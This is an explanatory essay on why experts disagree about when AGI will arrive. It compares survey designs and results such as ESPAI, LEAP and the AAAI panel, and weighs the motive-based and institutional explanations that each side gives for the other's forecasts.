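# Why experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and the motives they attribute to one another

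## What do experts disagree about when they forecast AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, with estimates ranging from next year to the next century. People who expect AGI soon often attribute the other side's caution to pride, narrow training or lack of access to the newest systems. People who expect it later often reply that the enthusiasts are selling something or repeating what their friends believe.

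Whether any of these explanations holds up depends on what the experts disagree about, and their headline dates are a poor guide to that. Two people who name different years may be forecasting different things, because AGI has no settled definition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and defined AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Other surveys ask about AI that can do every job, 90% of jobs, or only office work. AI could meet Field's definition long before it could do every job, since some jobs involve physical work such as rewiring a house.

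### What a timeline is

People in the field call a forecast of AGI's arrival a timeline. A timeline assigns probabilities to a range of years. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Published reports of her forecast would usually give only the median, 2045, as in "expert expects AGI in 2045".

Although the forecaster's median is 2045, she doesn't really expect AGI in that year. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it arrives within about four years, which is large when deciding whether to prepare, and a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. If her three answers had been 2042, 2045 and 2048, her median would be the same, but she would be much more certain about the timing.

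Medians can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose one forecaster gives a median of 2045, and a colleague gives a median of 2033 with a range from 2028 to 2075. A newspaper would report the two medians as a dispute, even though both forecasters take mostly the same years seriously. We can call a forecast long if its median is decades away and short if its median is within about ten years, but the range around either median may be very wide.

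### How the two main surveys work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023, sending it to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They got answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on AGI, they paid participants and kept hints about the subject out of the invitation. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. But it also means that the forecasts came mostly from researchers who had not thought extensively about the question.

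Each ESPAI respondent gives three points, each a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's points and average the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%, so it may be a date that no respondent would defend.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is smaller and more demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to question the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Experts earn $2,000 for completing a full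 year, and there are additional prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The institute chose prominent experts whom a government would be likely to consult, rather than a cross-section of the field. About 28% of those who accepted had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that their main results hardly changed.

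Both designs have the usual problems of expert surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring (the pull of whatever number a respondent has just seen) among them. The review argues that LEAP may help separate real changes of mind from noise because it questions the same people repeatedly.

### The present spread

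LEAP asked its panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote describes this bar as "top human performance", which is a considerably higher standard. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened.

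The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Assuming that AGI will arrive makes the forecast earlier. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with even odds that it comes by 2050 if it comes, gives a 40% chance by 2050. If one person held the panel's median beliefs, they would put the overall chance of AGI at 50% only by the late 2050s. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore somewhat overstates the panel's confidence.

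The leaders of AI companies are much bolder. Murphy and colleagues summarize their public predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and report that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would exist by 2026 or 2027. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. These statements are hard to compare with survey answers because they use loose definitions and give no numerical probabilities, and "probably" could mean 55% or 95%.

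People who work on AI safety give forecasts similar to those of the company leaders. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of risks to humanity's survival, surveyed their attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median year for a 25% chance of AGI was 2030, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2033. All 59 gave a year for a 50% chance that was earlier than the median LEAP expert's, and the latest was 2045.

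Differences in definition might explain a few years of this gap, but it is hard to see how they could explain all seventeen. The summit's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it includes manual workers such as builders and barbers, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. LEAP's is harder in others, because the system must be on sale and beat strong professionals in every office occupation, and a majority of the panel must agree that it exists.

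Selection is a more plausible explanation. People who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so a meeting of the field's leaders will lean toward early dates whoever is right. The organizers described the group as self-selected. The summit figures are good evidence of what influential safety people believe, but only weak evidence about AI experts in general.

### How far wording moves the answer

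ESPAI asked about human-level AI in two ways. One version was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

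This is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better than people would seem able to do every occupation too. Yet the dates are 69 years apart, and the gaps in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also more than sixty years. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) said they did not know why and offered some guesses. Respondents to the occupations version had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. They may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Only the tasks version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. So the gap can't be attributed purely to a single word, but none of these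 differences looks big enough to explain seven decades.

The same survey included a cleaner test, in which the researchers split respondents at random. Half named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. Logically, both answers express the same belief. For "every task", people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

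Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers, which show the effect more clearly. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of the milestone, their median answer was 20. When they were asked how likely the milestone was within 20 years, their median answer was 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. Nobody knows which format produces more accurate forecasts, and ESPAI gives the two equal weight.

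The summit's median and LEAP's are also seventeen years apart. Both surveys asked for years, so this effect cannot explain why they differ. But it suggests that a gap that large between two groups should not count as proof that they see the world differently until someone has compared the questions.

Adamczewski recommends against reducing ESPAI to a single median year. Combining tasks and occupations, and using a different averaging method, he puts the chance of full automation becoming feasible at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He has little confidence that his averaging method is better than the original one. Under either method, the respondents disagree widely. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. He also found that the 2047 figure has had far more publicity than the 2116 figure. People who learned AI researchers' views from the news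 have therefore probably heard only the earlier date.

The first version of LEAP's 2025 report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best match for what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, showed why the two numbers can differ. A panelist might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. She should then predict a share of about 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%), which is 13 percentage points higher than the chance she gives to rapid progress.

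At least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread the question, and others probably did too, because the descriptions of the three scenarios ran to more than three pages. The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design by arguing that researchers can score a prediction about a future vote, and pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. That is fair, since the mistake affected only one of 18 questions, but that question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know, and its answers are now hard to interpret.

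### Doubting the method is not a date

Another widely quoted number does not belong in this list, although it seems to. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a report on the future of AI research. The society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the report, which covers 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also ran a survey with 475 respondents, 67% of them academic and 19% corporate according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

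Scaling means improving AI mainly with more computing power, more data and larger models, and with few new scientific ideas. The 76% were therefore giving an opinion about how AGI might be reached, which doesn't determine when they expect it. A researcher among them can have a short forecast if she thinks somebody will find the missing idea within five years. Someone in the minority can think that scaling will work, but only after forty years of better chips. The question also leaves open what counts as "current". If a laboratory changes its training methods substantially but still builds on the same kind of network, some respondents would call that scaling and others a new approach.

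The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the result, since the survey question covered current approaches in general, not only language models. The AAAI figure does show that in early 2025 most of the respondents, who were mainly academics, doubted the leading companies' strategy, but it doesn't show how many of the doubters also expected AGI to take a long time.

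### Who counts as a dissenter

A dissenter is someone who rejects the prevailing view of the group judging them, so the same person can be a dissenter in one group and not in another. The invented forecaster with a median of 2045 would be unremarkable on the LEAP panel, perhaps a little early. At the summit, she would have tied for the latest date among 59 people. An executive who expects AGI before 2030 would think her badly out of touch. Among ESPAI respondents, she would seem typical to those who had answered about tasks and far too optimistic to those who had answered about occupations.

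Long AGI timelines are normal among the experts whom the large surveys reach, but unusual among the heads of AI companies and the leaders of AI safety. LEAP found no systematic difference between its industry members and its other experts, so the divide is not between industry and everyone else. Company heads are a much smaller group than the people who work in their industry.

Experts may not know how their forecasts compare with their colleagues'. Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. About 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". The forecasts in that survey varied so widely that many respondents must have been wrong about what their colleagues thought.

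This complicates explanations that appeal to conformity, because people who adopt the forecasts of those around them would move toward 2033 at a safety meeting and toward 2050 or later in most university departments. Explanations that appeal to courage have the same problem, since a professor who announces a short forecast and a laboratory employee who announces a long one can both truthfully claim to be defying their peers.

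### Motives and institutions

People explaining a forecast they reject tend to confuse two kinds of explanation that need separate tests. A motive explanation attributes the forecast to interests, emotions or social position instead of the evidence the forecaster cites. On this account, a professor predicts AGI in 2060 because an earlier arrival would make her life's work obsolete, and an executive predicts 2028 because he has investors to impress. An institutional explanation attributes the forecast to the forecaster's workplace, funding, training or access to information, and implies no bad faith. On this account, the professor predicts 2060 because her department cannot pay for heavy use of the strongest models, and the executive predicts 2028 because he sees unreleased results every week and talks mostly to other people who see them.

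If the professor simply lacks access to frontier models (the most capable at the time), a year of free use should change her forecast, or at least her reasons for it. It should change them much less if she is protecting her life's work. Funding makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, because a grant can both limit what a researcher gets to see and give her a reason to prefer one answer.

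People's forecasts can also influence where they work. Someone who expects AGI by the early 2030s has a stronger reason to work on AI safety, or at a company trying to build AGI, than someone who expects it in 2080. People with short forecasts would then be concentrated in those workplaces even if neither salaries nor colleagues had influenced anyone's estimate.

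## How are long forecasts dismissed, and what motives are given for them?

People often reject a long forecast without mentioning motives. They say the forecast is out of date, or that the forecaster got earlier questions wrong or doesn't know enough about AI. Anyone can check whether these complaints are right without guessing at the forecaster's motives.

### Dismissals that cite no motive

Benjamin Todd's treatment of superforecasters is a good example of how long forecasts are dismissed. Todd writes for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, and has argued since early 2025 that there is a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, was first published in March 2025 as *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*. It covers five groups, including 33 superforecasters from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion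 Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, under a definition that includes some robotic abilities. They gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 on a differently worded question, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*.

Todd gives this group little weight, for four reasons. Its forecasts predate ChatGPT, which led many people to shorten their estimates. Its members have already been wrong about how fast the computing power used to train AI would grow. They lack expertise in AI, and they earned their reputation by predicting near-term political events, a skill that may not carry over to a radically new technology.

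Critics are right that the tournament's forecast is old. The tournament closed to updates on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a newer forecast in spring 2026, with a median year of 2047, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The definitions differ too much to say how far superforecasters have moved since 2022, but their forecast was still long after they had seen more than three years of progress since ChatGPT. Anyone who rejected the 2022 forecast only because of its age should take the 2026 one more seriously.

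How much the error about computing power matters depends on how the superforecasters reached their AGI dates. Someone who thinks AGI mainly requires more computing power should expect it sooner when computing power grows faster than she predicted, but someone who thinks the field lacks an important idea has much less reason to. Todd doesn't say which view the superforecasters held. He has since made a broader case against their record in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), where he scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most.

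The complaint about expertise is the easiest to abuse, because every group lacks some kind of expertise or has some reason to lean one way. Todd points out that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and that a specialist in one type of algorithm may be a poor judge of trends across the field. Samotsvety, a team of very successful superforecasters who had studied AI more closely than the other superforecasters, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, but Todd notes that its members were already unusually interested in AI. A reader could therefore find a reason to discount either Samotsvety or the superforecasters who knew less about AI.

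Todd criticizes every group he reviews, including those with short forecasts. He grants that company leaders have the best view of the next systems, but notes that they have an incentive to hype their work and have been too optimistic before. He concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030. Taken alone, his criticisms of the superforecasters would suggest a much shorter forecast than his review supports.

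### Hoskins's five claims

Allen Hoskins makes a fuller and much less charitable case in *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*, a 2023 guest post on the writer Alexey Guzey's website. He says experts put AGI about forty years away and full automation almost a century away, while technology companies expect radical change within a decade. He offers five explanations of different kinds.

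| Claim | How it would lengthen a forecast | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling makes most experts' work irrelevant | They won't admit that AGI is near, because that would make their careers pointless | Motive |
| Experts don't count engineering as real progress | Gains from larger models leave their forecasts unchanged | Institutional (training) |
| Academics lack the money and access to study frontier models | They judge the field by weaker systems | Institutional |
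| Academics avoid industry because it would limit their freedom | They never get the access that might change their minds | A motive for choosing a job, with an institutional effect on the forecast |
| Experts extrapolate from a slower past | They expect the next decade to resemble those they remember | Ordinary error |

Hoskins supports the claim about irrelevance by describing the field in 2023. The strongest models all used the transformer, a neural-network design that Google introduced in 2017, and companies improved them mainly with more hardware, better data and careful tuning. Researchers working on brain-inspired models, or on systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, contributed little. They could not simply switch to making transformers bigger, because universities reward novelty.

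This is a believable account of why many academics might dislike scaling. But Hoskins quotes no researcher who felt this way, and he doesn't show that people whose work is threatened by scaling give later dates than people whose work benefits from it. The motive also doesn't clearly lead to a late date. The success of a rival method threatens a researcher who works on brain-inspired models, but she could protect her pride just as well by predicting that her own method will produce AGI in eight years. Wounded pride would explain doubts about scaling better than it explains long forecasts, and the AAAI survey shows how easily people confuse the two.

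One result from the 2023 ESPAI survey, which Hoskins could not have seen, looks more favorable to him. The median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and only 10% by 2043. For AI doing every task better or more cheaply than people, the forecast in the same survey was 25% by the early 2030s. However, respondents gave late dates for whole occupations in general, so the figure for AI researchers is little evidence that they think their own work is special until someone compares it with their answers about other people's jobs.

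Hoskins's second claim is that scientists choose their methods early and then form beliefs about what intelligence requires. A neuroscientist who expects to need a theory of the brain will see a larger language model as a better imitation of intelligence and won't count it as progress. As evidence, he jokes that someone thought of asking the model to think step by step, and this improved its performance more than years of conference papers had. He concludes that most experts will "simply not update" their timelines in response to scaling.

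That prediction did badly. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, and the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, as 80,000 Hours reports. Researchers did change their minds, though perhaps too little. Hoskins also attributes the belief that scaling isn't enough to people having the wrong training, but explaining where people got a technical claim doesn't show that it's false.

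Hoskins is right that access was unequal, but a delay of months doesn't easily explain a disagreement of decades. In 2023 most academics could use only small models and older public ones, while companies tested stronger systems for months before releasing them. A professor who sees every model six months late should have a picture of the field that is about six months old. The delay would matter more only if the companies' private results showed something about the trend that released models don't, such as a method that keeps improving at ten times the scale, and Hoskins doesn't argue that they did.

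He explains why the lack of access might last. Academics want to choose their own questions, he says, and at a company they might spend years on work that nobody outside reads or cites. He gives no figures on how many researchers turn down industry jobs for these reasons. Even if many do, a professor who values her independence and underestimates models she cannot use has made an honest mistake.

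Hoskins argues that the past is a poor guide, citing specialized chips, the thousands of scientists at large technology companies, and Microsoft's $10 billion investment in AI. These are good reasons to expect faster progress, but they aren't evidence about how experts reason. He says that most heads of academic laboratories grew up when neural networks barely worked, but he doesn't compare their forecasts with those of younger colleagues. Experience can also help older researchers forecast, because they have seen earlier waves of hype end in "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed.

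Hoskins concludes that experts can either accept that they may be about to lose everything or keep saying that AGI is far away, and that they overwhelmingly choose the latter. Only his claim about irrelevance supports this. Academics who have never used a frontier model, or who sincerely expect the future to be like the past, aren't refusing to face that loss. He also attributes long forecasts to poor access and bad extrapolation, which leaves fewer of them for pride to explain.

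### Turing on intellectuals

The idea that clever people resist thinking machines out of pride is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

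Alan Turing replied to nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He thought this feeling affected most people who considered the subject. He thought it was likely to be strongest in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He saw no need to refute the objection and suggested consolation instead.

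In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Alan Turing warned that the experts who planned a computer's work might refuse to let the machine take over their job and defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In a 1951 radio talk, he expected great opposition from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job", but thought they would probably be wrong to worry because there would be plenty of work in trying to understand the machines.

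Turing's 1951 remark was about opposition to building intelligent machines, though it sounds like Hoskins's first claim. Someone can oppose such machines and still expect them soon. A person who fears for her job has more reason to oppose a machine she expects in five years than one she expects in fifty.

Turing also had an explanation that involved no motive. People have seen thousands of machines, he wrote, nearly all ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and they conclude that machines must be like that. He believed that many of these limits came from small storage capacity. His explanation is close to Hoskins's claim about extrapolating from the past, but it is more useful because he identified what would have to change. He also answered the mathematical and philosophical objections separately, on their merits, rather than using motives to avoid argument.

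### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, gives the most careful modern version of this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people in this position are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave. He argues that nothing will do the same for AGI, because people will always be able to argue about what an impressive result means.

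He distrusts experts who are confident that AGI is decades away for several reasons, some of which imply no bad faith. One is that the date depends on what the leading project knows, so a researcher with average knowledge of the field is poorly placed to predict it. Another is that researchers judge the difficulty of AGI by their current tools. He estimated that one graduate student in machine learning could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

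In one account, the famous members of a conference panel mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky, in the audience, asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's earlier statements were not based on any model of future progress. He called them "socially desirable verbal behavior", meant to dampen hype and win applause.

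The silence suggests that the panelists had not thought much about the next two years, but it is weaker evidence about why they thought AGI was far off. They had to name the *least* impressive safe prediction, which is hard even for someone who could list a dozen very impressive ones. Yudkowsky also says that most talk of AGI being near isn't based on a model either, so his test should count against confident people on both sides.

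One of his historical examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. Another is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. But a reader of the essay pointed out that such forecasts need not be mistakes. If you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If breakthroughs are that unpredictable, an unbiased forecaster could still be saying "decades" the year before AGI.

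Yudkowsky also blames social pressure for the gap between ESPAI's forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation, which was 77 years in the 2016 survey. He thinks people give such answers when they cannot make an estimate but have a sense of what they ought to say. Todd suspects instead that respondents were not thinking carefully. Either could explain the gap, as could the order of the questions, and nothing in the survey favors the social pressure explanation.

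### Scaling and its critics

Hoskins's view of scaling has two well-known predecessors. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of teaching machines by trial and error, argued that researchers kept building human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, only for general methods that used more computing power to do better. He thought that researchers found building in knowledge personally satisfying, and that the field had been slow to learn from these failures because they discredited its favorite approach. The essay gives a motive for researchers' choice of methods, but it doesn't say when AGI will arrive.

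In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern used GPT-3, which OpenAI had just announced, to argue for the hypothesis that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences at a very large scale. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, which is more skeptical, quotes Gwern's statement of the hypothesis. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Gwern writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper met "much scoffing" about the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks.

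Gwern criticizes the experts who confidently predicted that scaling would fail, but he admits that the size of its success surprised him. He has since written that neural networks had seemed a very long way off to nearly everyone, himself included. Gwern is an independent writer with no academic field to defend, yet he made much the same mistake as the professors, which suggests that people can make it without a career motive.

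### Dismissing danger is not the same as expecting AGI late

Other writers use similar explanations for a different belief, that AI isn't dangerous. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes researchers who had long insisted that human-level AI was possible, but began to call it impossible or very remote when people raised its risks. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first. Russell treats long forecasts mainly as an excuse for ignoring the danger. Roman Yampolskiy's "AI Risk Skepticism" (2021) is also mainly about risk. It classifies the objections to AI risk and looks for their causes, including researchers' interest in continuing their own work.

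*5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* uses invented characters to explain why people dismiss x-risks, or risks to humanity's survival. Alan, a manager at a technology company, plays down the danger because the AI boom will pay for a house and his daughter's education. Joep, a scientist, copes with anxiety by denying its cause. Ada, a young researcher, skips her slides on extinction after hearing two confident senior speakers. The post acknowledges that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk, but leaves them out as beyond its scope.

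Alan's case shows why we can't simply reuse these motives to explain long forecasts. His salary gives him a reason to say that AI is safe, but also to say that AGI is coming soon, because a company that seems close to AGI attracts money. If self-interest decided his opinions, he would expect AGI soon and think the danger was low. Only one of the five stories involves timing. In it, a podcast host called Dario dismisses the danger partly because he thinks AGI is far off, which makes the danger harder for him to imagine. The story gives no reason for his forecast.

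### The reasons that long forecasters give

Most of these explanations barely address the technical reasons people give for long forecasts. One is that people can learn a new task from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Another is that models can fail at tasks that seem easy for anything truly intelligent, which makes it risky to let them do important work unsupervised. Companies can train models most easily where a computer can grade the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but much professional work has no such grader. The internet supplied a vast record of human writing, but there is no comparable record of people carrying out long projects on their computers. Good training data and money for larger models may also run short. Robotics lags behind other AI, which matters if AGI has to do physical jobs. If scaling is not enough, someone must find a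 new method and then make it work, and nobody knows how long that would take.

Some of the skeptics' evidence is out of date. As recently as 2025, they could say that language models had made no important discoveries. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. This refutes the argument that such systems cannot make discoveries, at least in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience, or do good work where nobody can check the answer quickly.

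People with short forecasts also answer the argument about new methods by pointing to large language models, which were the subject of a few obscure papers in 2018. Seven years later, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. The next method might spread even faster, they argue, because researchers now have far more computing power and better software. Skeptics reply that those seven years of growth did not produce AGI, so the example gives no reason to expect that the next seven will.

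## What motives are attributed to people who forecast AGI soon?

Skeptics also explain short forecasts by motive, and their explanations closely resemble those just described. The most common charge is that people who expect AGI soon profit from saying so. Other charges are that they repeat what their friends believe or hope for something close to religious salvation.

### Money and publicity

The fullest version of the charge that people forecast AGI soon for money is "The AI Timelines Scam", a 2019 blog post by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at a nonprofit that studies AI risk. She writes that an unnamed AI organization said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of its reasons were secret because publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers admired this as a very good lie because nobody could disprove it.

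Taylor argues that predicting early dates attracts funding. Her example is Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that scientists would be able to simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union later put hundreds of millions of euros into the Human Brain Project, which he founded, but the project did not produce the simulation. Fear of a rival can also attract money. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, and American companies and the Defense Department responded with large programs. The Japanese project missed its main goals. In 1992 the New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to get government money.

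These cases show that a bold promise can bring in money, but not how often it does. Taylor doesn't count the bold proposals that funders rejected or the cautious ones they paid for. The Japanese case is also mainly about exaggerating a competitor rather than giving an early date.

The rest of her argument is about how the field treats its critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time could not produce general intelligence. He later recalled that AI researchers at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. In 2018 Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning (the neural-network method behind today's AI), pointed out that one of its pioneers now seemed to agree with him about its limits. Other researchers replied that they had known about those limits for years, or that he should offer a solution instead of complaining. Taylor thinks the demand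 for a solution favors short forecasts, because a critic who must propose a better route to AGI gives the public another reason to expect AGI soon.

Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers Taylor quoted, replied that she had left out some context. He said that Marcus tended to speak rosily about AGI arriving fairly soon, and that he himself was considerably more skeptical. So Taylor's example of pressure toward short forecasts was partly one skeptic criticizing another. She added a note saying that she objected to the rule regardless of what the people applying it believed about when AGI would arrive.

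Despite her title, Taylor thinks these people are mostly deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. She also says she isn't certain that AGI won't arrive within 20 years, or by 2039. The median answers from the LEAP panel in spring 2026 imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then, so the organization's claim is still bolder than the typical expert's.

In *The Myth of AGI*, sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender (2025) extend the charge to public policy. They argue that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. In a leaked agreement, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender say that talk of AGI helps executives collect investment and public money while avoiding accountability, and that it helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI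 laws that the US House of Representatives had passed. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise of imminent AGI biases many debates about AI's effects on society.

The incentive is real, as Todd grants, but companies can profit from a belief their leaders sincerely hold. Hanna and Bender show who benefits when people expect AGI soon, but those same people would benefit even if the expectation were correct.

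Skeptics can also reject a short forecast without citing a motive. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the heads of AI companies think AGI is close by citing an argument that Alan Chan and colleagues had recently published. According to that argument, AI already does much of the work of AI research and will do all of it by 2028, after which progress will become extremely fast. Hattiangadi and her colleagues object that progress also depends on hardware, data and perhaps discoveries in cognitive science, and that a shortage of any of these could delay it. They call the expectation of AGI soon "baseless", which is too strong, because a forecast made uncertain by possible bottlenecks can still have some basis. Their objection is still more useful than accusing forecasters of a financial motive, because researchers can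 look for the bottlenecks.

### What commenters said to Taylor

The blogger Scott Alexander objected to Taylor's use of "scam" for reasoning that might be sincere but biased. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who argued AGI would arrive soon worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticized were professors.

He mainly objected that she had looked for pressure in only one direction. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressure toward long forecasts, which would make her examples weak evidence about which pressure is stronger. He suggested a structured comparison, such as surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

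Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally convincing essay on the other side without lying. Other commenters offered some points for that side. One wrote that long forecasts were the dominant view in the field and that researchers associated short ones with hype. Many feared that the field would lose credibility and funding if the bubble burst, especially those who had lived through the AI winters. Taylor acknowledged some pressure to hold mainstream opinions, including fairly long forecasts. Concern about funding can push a researcher toward short or long forecasts, since an exaggerated promise may win a grant this year but contribute to a collapse in funding ten years later.

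Alexander's point about nonprofits applies to some of the best-known forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. He later helped write "AI 2027", a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The hosts of Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, read the five authors' biographies on air. Alexander's four co-authors were a former OpenAI researcher, the co-founder of AI Digest, the founder of a policy center, and a Harvard student. According to their biographies, none of the five was working for an AI company.

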